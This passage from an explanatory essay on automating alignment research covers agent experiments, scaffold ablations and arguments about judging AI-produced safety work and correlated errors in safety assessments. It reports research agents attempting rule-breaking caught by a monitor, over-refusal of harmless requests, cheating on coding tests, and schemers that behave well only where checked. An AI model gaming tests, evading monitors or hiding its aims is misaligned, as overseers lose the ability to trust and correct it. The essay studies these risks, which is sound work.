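The team also did 30 new runs that each started from one human idea. It told the agents to carry out the idea faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same failures, agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well.

Another experiment on jailbreaks tested whether varied starting ideas would help. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one idea that all five agents shared, and seven with a different idea for each agent. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but well within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea did make the early work more varied. The entropy of those teams' mix of methods was 1.9 bits at the start, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about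 20 methods. By the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family.

In the spring study, by contrast, the agents that Wen and colleagues studied did better with assigned directions. Chance may account for part of the disagreement, since the spring study compared two teams and the August result rests on many more runs. The studies also assigned different kinds of directions, as the spring ones left the agents to think of a method, while the August ones were complete methods. Every team in August also began with a detailed survey of the field, which may have made one more human suggestion redundant.

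The problems also differed in how much researchers already knew about them. Sycophancy has a large literature with a favoured remedy, and 98% of the methods for it trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If researchers already know roughly what works, agents lose little by converging on it. In weak-to-strong supervision, nobody knew which family of methods was best, so it probably helped more to keep pursuing several. On this reading, directions from people are most useful on the problems that researchers understand least.

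The August experiment also helps to explain why the agents beat the human ideas. Agents that started from the human ideas and worked on them for many rounds did as well as agents that started from their own. This suggests that the human ideas were not bad starting points, and that much of the earlier gap probably came from the chance to learn from results. The evidence is imperfect, because the agents were free to drop an idea that did badly, but it fits the findings of Si and colleagues, whose language model improved greatly when a program showed it the scores of its earlier ideas.

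These results don't show that agents can work without any human direction. People chose the ten failures, decided what counted as improvement and wrote most of the literature in the surveys. Chen and colleagues tested giving one suggestion at the start of a run. They did not test whether a researcher who followed the work and redirected it halfway would have helped more or less.

### Short sessions and an external memory

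Every round was a fresh session, so an agent had only its file of methods and scores as a record of its earlier attempts, and only the forum as a record of the other agents' work. With 50 agents and 1,601 methods, each agent completed about 32 rounds on average. Each run was limited to 48 hours, so a round took at most about an hour and a half on average, including the half-hour of training.

The project was long-horizon work, but no session had to last for days because the scaffold provided continuity between sessions. This is strong evidence that empirical alignment research does not need a model that can keep track of a project from beginning to end. People can also read and edit the file, as they can with the records in LawZero's design.

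The sessions, files and score to maximise together still form an agent in LawZero's sense, and each session contains an agent that writes and debugs code. The design shows that developers can keep a long-lived goal in the scaffold and use short-lived sessions to pursue it. This resembles Drexler's services, although his would not choose their own methods for improving on the last result.

To find out which parts of the scaffold matter, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with some of them missing:

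| What the agents had | Gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No forum | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a survey written beforehand | 29.4% |
| Neither internet nor survey | 20.7% |

Agents scored six points lower without the forum and almost nine points lower without the survey. Agents that kept the survey but lost the internet scored six points higher than agents with everything, and it's hard to see why web access would do so much harm. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same arrangement differed by more than these gaps, so the table is weak evidence for the effect of any single part. The team also did not test removing the memory file or letting an agent work in one continuous session, which would have been the most informative tests of whether long sessions are worth having.

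The later hours of a run seem to have added less than the first ones. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. The team also audited four methods from different places in the ranking for each of two failures, deception and prompt injection. For deception, a method near the middle did as well as the winner (5.4 on Petri's scale, compared with 5.7), and for prompt injection the difference was only 0.4 points. This is too few methods to show that the rest of the search was wasted, but a higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model.

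Persistence helped more on larger models. In two week-long runs, 12 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once, scored by Petri. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the score was about 20 after one day and eventually reached 39, though it did not improve during the last 80 hours and 112 submissions. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 17 after one day to 22 near the end of the week.

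Freedom over methods also mattered, separately from freedom over time. The team restricted three sycophancy runs to certain kinds of training. When agents could only have the model imitate example answers, their best methods closed 4.5% of the gap with data they were free to construct and 6% with public data. When they could also use self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a second copy of itself gives to each possible next word, they closed 18.7%. With no such restriction they closed 26.4%, mainly by improving the copy that served as the teacher. They pushed its internal activations away from a pattern associated with sycophancy, so the other copy learned from more honest answers.

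A predictor could also have proposed that method, because the restriction applied to the content of the proposals, not to who ran the experiments. The August design would also suit a test with a predictor, of a kind that nobody has run on weak-to-strong supervision. The agents had to write each paper before seeing any results, so a person could approve it then. Reviewing 160 papers per failure at five minutes each would take about 13 hours. Somebody would still have to turn the papers into working code, and the study does not separate the agents' skill at this from their skill at choosing methods.

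### When experiments take days

This work depended on quick experiments. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and that observing them reliably may take many such runs. The automated researchers could then test far fewer ideas. Chen and colleagues still expect alignment research to continue, but worry that it will fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

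If testing one method took three days instead of an hour and a half, five agents would need 96 days to test 160 methods, and could test only about 23 in two weeks. More chips would help, but each test would also use more computing. The approach that worked in August relied on many quick attempts to make up for uncertain judgement, and it would now need far more time and computing. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest outcome forecasters, better rules for stopping an experiment early, and a search for quick measurements that predict the slow ones.

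Their warning is a good reason to doubt that the August results will extend to harder problems. It is less clearly an argument for long-horizon agents. The model being tested in such an experiment has to be an agent that works for days, because the misbehaviour would not otherwise appear, but the researcher does not have to be one. A person or a predictor could choose which model to test and in what situation, and a program could start the run and record it.

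By Amdahl's law, waiting for human approval also slows research proportionally less when experiments are slow. An eight-hour wait makes a 90-minute cycle more than six times as long, but a three-day cycle only 11% longer. The choice of experiment matters more when a bad one wastes three days, so there is more reason to have an experienced person or a good forecaster review it first.

Agents would still be useful while the experiment runs. If a three-day run breaks in the evening and nobody checks it until morning, the project loses a night. OpenAI's agents already monitor and restart runs comparatively well, and this work needs much narrower autonomy than deciding what to study.

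### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model worked on much weaker ones. If companies use AI to align its successors, the trainer may be weaker than the model it trains. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at testing this case by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general capability. The early version had learned from some data about good behaviour but had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training.

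To keep experiments fast, the team let Sonnet 5 create training data but not change the training method. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together. The team rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse, or that made the model more suspicious of being tested or refuse more harmless requests. The check on refusals was necessary because, in the earlier week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48, more than double the best acceptable one, but refused too many harmless requests.

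In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the released version of Opus 4.8, with its full alignment training, closed 72%. The best set had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe for language models, used roughly 300,000 pairs of responses for a similar purpose.

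This result is impressive, but it does not mean that 2,400 examples can replace a company's alignment training, which has to cover far more than ten failures. Petri guided the search here, so the 65% lacks the independent check that audits provided in the main experiments. The team also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could reintroduce the misbehaviour.

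Sonnet 5 had very little agency in this trial. It produced data, and other software trained and audited the model. A person could read all 2,400 examples in about 40 hours at a minute each, although they might miss a subtle pattern spread across many harmless-looking examples. An agent that could also rewrite the training code would be much harder to check.

Such checks are worthwhile because research agents do not always follow their instructions. In the main experiments, a monitoring model found attempts to break the rules in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). None of the 39 was among the methods the team reported. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, since such attempts tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but it does not assume that this will be true of future models.

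## Alignment research whose results cannot be scored

In both of Anthropic's studies, the agents used a score to learn which methods worked. A company cannot use a score to determine whether those methods would also work on a model that hides its intentions, or whether dozens of encouraging results justify releasing a new model. People have to judge this, with whatever help AI can give them. Carlsmith (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025) and Bowkis and colleagues examine how that judgement could fail.

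### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating research. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, while process-focused evaluation examines who or what produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims. Someone who knows no physics can still consider the authors' reputation and whether other experts reviewed the book.

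Most real judgements combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. Those qualities are good evidence only because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story, and they would be weak evidence if Bob were a superintelligence.

Researchers usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they know less about what an AI is trying to do. They can learn more by studying how its behaviour generalises. Suppose people can check answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and treat the result as evidence about level 3. A scheming model could defeat this test by behaving well wherever people can check. A model that had merely learned to satisfy the checkers could also pass at level 2 and fail at level 3. Researchers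 can also look inside the model for signs of its aims.

A system can scheme only if it makes plans, understands its own situation and has long-term goals. Carlsmith doubts that alignment research requires systems with all of these. The field has a long-term aim, but a system could contribute by doing limited tasks with short-term targets, as under MONA. He also suggests that non-agentic AI could do some of the work. Others have told him that any AI capable of serious science would scheme by default, and he points out that this view implies strong predictions about what non-scheming AI can achieve. The August agents did useful research in short sessions, which is some evidence against this view, although their work was well below the level Carlsmith has in mind.

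Limited goals would give people more reason to trust the system, but they would not make its research any easier to check.

### Using checkable research to check the rest

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can check it, not on the kind of thinking it involves. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but he counts it as ordinary science because experiments and mathematics could test it. His examples of conceptual alignment research include the first proposals for AI debate, attempts to define agency, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

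He proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and test whether a debate between AI systems helps those people notice the mistakes. They could also ask a model trained only on older data to forecast events that have since happened.

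Each of these experiments tests a checking method on questions whose answers somebody knows. People would have to assume that the method also works on questions whose answers nobody knows. The plan would benefit from agents because it needs a huge number of experiments, but the agents would not have to settle the conceptual questions themselves.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI as good as top alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he accepts that the argument for trusting such an AI would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

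### A wrong assessment without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. It gives the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming. They describe how it could be badly wrong even if the current agents are not trying to sabotage it:

1. Researchers measure stand-ins for the new agents' alignment, such as honesty.
2. People and agents judge what the stand-ins imply. People misjudge this systematically, and agents learn from people's judgements.
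3. Reviewers approve some of the mistaken results.
4. Somebody combines the results and underestimates how many of them could be wrong for the same reason.
5. The company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their successors.

At first, people would do most of the judging. Later, agents would invent their own measures of success and write the assessments, and people would review the work much as a funding body reviews what its grants have produced. A flaw in an agent's measure would affect all the later work that used it.

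In other sciences, later experiments correct bad judgement. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. If a safety assessment is wrong, the experiment that reveals the mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. Carlsmith contrasts this with capabilities research, where a team whose training run fails can try again.

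Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more errors in research done by AI agents than in research done by people. Agents will learn to produce work that looks right, and they will also make some mistakes that people rarely make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors. Agents will also produce more work than people can read carefully, and people may be unable to understand some of their arguments.

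### Ten papers with one assumption

The fourth step can fail even if the uncertainty stated in every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten depend on the assumption that the "persona selection model", one theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do, is correct.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose researchers start with a 20% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper reports a test that the model passed. A model that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming model passes each test half the time if the shared assumption is right, and every time if it's wrong. The probability that the assumption is wrong is 10%.

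For a single paper, a scheming model has a 55% chance of passing (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1). Treating ten papers as independent gives 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, as its chance of passing them all. But the assumption is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the correct figure is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10%. The table shows the resulting probability that the model is scheming.

| Papers | If their errors were independent | With the shared assumption |
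|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the careless calculation understates the risk by a factor of about 39. Another 90 papers would hardly reduce the true risk, but an experiment that lowered the probability of a wrong assumption from 10% to 5% would halve it, to 1.3%.

Averaging opinions has the same limit. If *n* estimates each have a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is:

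σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Suppose copies of a model each estimate a risk with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors were independent, averaging ten estimates would reduce the typical error to 3.2 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates would reduce it only to 7.4 points, and averaging a thousand only to 7.1.

Some shared errors are easy to anticipate, such as those of two papers that use the same technique. Engineers who write safety cases already map such dependencies with diagrams called Bayesian belief networks. Other shared errors may appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would be wrong at the same time. An agent could pick a few key papers so that there are fewer results to combine, but people would then depend on its choice.

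Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents to do better on tasks that people misjudge, and find problems with both. The first is to train them on an easier task and rely on generalisation. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But people can't tell whether this has worked unless they can judge the new experiment. The second is to split the task into parts that people can judge. Some parts will remain fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are related. Separately, Barnes and Christiano found that long arguments can contain hidden errors.

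A more modest proposal is to have agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate model would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its accuracy would show how much the new studies had preserved. People would have less to read and fewer connections to work out, but an error shared across the original research could carry over into the new studies.

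### Whether judging is easier than doing

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth argues that people can't delegate work they don't understand. He describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

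According to Wentworth, people who hand alignment research to AI would be in the client's position. They might misunderstand a good answer or accept a bad one. They might also not notice the failure, and then they couldn't learn from it and try again. He advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to become more expert in it first, since even partial understanding makes someone a better client.

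In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims that evaluation is easier than generation in academic research, including alignment research. He acknowledges exceptions, such as that signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. A review published with Wentworth's post makes a similar argument in reply and adds that if people couldn't recognise good ideas, even someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone. The reviewer still thinks delegation would require great caution and strong protection against deception.

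However, judging ideas can be much easier than inventing them and still be too unreliable to act on. Suppose 100 of 10,000 ideas are sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones. The reviewer accepts 90 sound ideas and 495 flawed ones, so only about 15% of the accepted ideas are sound. This is far better than the 1% expected from picking at random, but a company that acted on an accepted idea would probably be making a mistake.

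A second reviewer with the same accuracy would raise the share to 77% if their errors were independent of the first reviewer's, but would add nothing if they had the same blind spots. If the AI had learned those blind spots so well that reviewers accepted half of its flawed ideas, the share would fall to 1.8%, little better than chance. Leike's claim is therefore most useful where reviewers make different mistakes and nobody has trained the AI on their approval.

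### How well AI handles conceptual questions

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that his team at Anthropic focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without much success. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that help models reason make little difference. He does not think this has to stop automation, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong supervision. In other areas, they could write a scoring guide, see how agents exploit it, and revise it.

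Some studies have tested conceptual reasoning itself. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) contains 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rated each critique, and the test is how closely a model's ratings match theirs. Experts can rate a critique without knowing which ethical theory is true, because people who disagree about the conclusion can often agree that an objection is good.

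One of the arguments is an attempt to derive a moral claim from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters with the second, which implies that all her moral beliefs are true. One critique of the argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which sounds right but mistakes a report of a moral belief for a moral claim. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

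More capable models generally did better. When ranking critiques of the same argument, GPT-5 had an error score of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, and sometimes made its ratings worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefits don't carry over to conceptual tasks. If so, this is evidence against relying on generalisation from checkable tasks to conceptual ones, although the models tested were all from 2025 or earlier.

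The scores also depend mostly on one expert's judgement. A model could do fairly well by recognising writing style, because the team's long critiques were almost always good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports scores on this test out of 100. The test's creators estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85, because experts don't fully agree. A test like this can show that a model judges arguments about as well as experts do, but not that it judges them better.

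Anthropic has combined several tests into an index of conceptual reasoning. One test has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many about situations in which someone reliably predicts what a model will do. Experts agreed on the answers beforehand, so these questions are easier to check than most conceptual research.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning can improve how well models evaluate such arguments, and suggests using the resulting judges to train other models. This would make feedback much easier to obtain, but a model trained against a judge could learn to exploit its mistakes. The mistakes of the forecaster that Lin and colleagues used were exploited in this way until real experiments corrected it, but conceptual research has few experiments that could correct a judge.

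It is harder to test whether models can produce good conceptual research. Leike reports that Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed his team's brainstorming interview for researchers. That is encouraging, but he also says that Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, so the interview measures only part of what matters in a researcher.

Researchers also need to know how well people catch mistakes in AI research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty work without telling them and count how many flaws they find. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work as it stands. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team uses AI help to look for them.

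### What a predictor would inherit

A predictor like LawZero's would not learn to please reviewers, and it might also combine evidence better. One of the theories it weighs could be that the assumption behind all ten papers is wrong. The predictor would then report a 2.5% risk of scheming instead of 0.06%. An agent could do the same calculation, but only if somebody had trained or instructed it to look for shared assumptions.

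The predictor would still need a probability that the assumption is wrong, and the example simply supplied 10%. If no experiment can test the assumption, that probability depends on how the predictor weighs theories before it sees any data. Starting from 2% would give a 0.5% risk of scheming, and starting from 30% would give 7%. A company might release the model at a 0.5% risk but not at 7%, and no available result would show which starting point was better.

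The difficulty of scoring results also applies to a predictor, which can answer a fuzzy question honestly without being able to settle it. Bowkis and colleagues mention the hope that a model trained to predict the results of alignment experiments might also predict whether a system will scheme after its release, but they object that people can't check this kind of generalisation directly.

A predictor would also share some other weaknesses that Bowkis and colleagues describe. It could make mistakes that people don't recognise, and if everyone consulted the same predictor, its errors would affect the whole field.

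### What agents would add

Agents can make the problem worse by producing more research than people can check. A reviewer who spends four hours on a paper can read ten in a 40-hour week. If agents write 100 that week, the reviewer can read ten properly or spend 24 minutes on each of the 100. It is dangerous for a company to rely on papers that nobody has read carefully, whereas ignoring them only wastes work. A program that sends thousands of questions to a predictor could create the same backlog.

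Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, pointed out in a comment on Leike's 2026 essay that agents also make many small decisions that reviewers never see. A model writing research code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and it makes such judgements throughout the project. Leike replied that most of these decisions don't matter much, and that people who still oversee the important results can adjust their instructions when they see agents repeating a mistake.

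The work can be hard to check even if Leike is right about most of the decisions. If a project involves 200 small judgements, only two of which matter, and an agent gets 5% of them wrong, about one project in ten will contain an important error. A reviewer who doesn't know which two matter has to check all 200. In research with a predictor, people would make more of these decisions themselves, and although they would make mistakes too, they would know what they had decided.

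On the other hand, agents can sometimes make a fuzzy question less fuzzy. If ten papers share a testable assumption, agents could run the experiments quickly.

### Badly posed questions

Wentworth's client needs an expert who will say that the request makes no sense. A predictor could do this without taking initiative if people asked it to. Suppose a researcher wants to know which kind of preference training produces the least sycophancy. A predictor might rank the options correctly but not mention Yang and colleagues' finding that most sycophancy arises before that stage. A scaffold could follow every question with a second one about what the first assumes and how likely each assumption is to be true. The predictor would still need to know the relevant research.

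This works less well when the problem is one people don't think to ask about. For example, somebody had to look at the outputs to discover that some of Yang and colleagues' models were inventing extra questions. An agent that reads the outputs as it works might notice such a problem. Whether it reports the problem depends on its training, since an agent rewarded for a high score has little reason to question that score.

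Wentworth also describes a mistake that concerns the system more than the question. In the example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question, so its answer has nothing to do with the plan. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly finds no attempt to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. LawZero tries to prevent this confusion by separating the truth of a claim from what a person would say about it, but people would still need to understand which of the two they were getting.

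Researchers could test how well AI identifies bad questions. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes, meeting records and code from completed projects, and comparing how well agents and people continue the work. Projects whose question changed halfway would be especially useful. Researchers could give a predictor the same records, along with the standing question about assumptions, and check whether it flagged the need for the change as often as an agent did.
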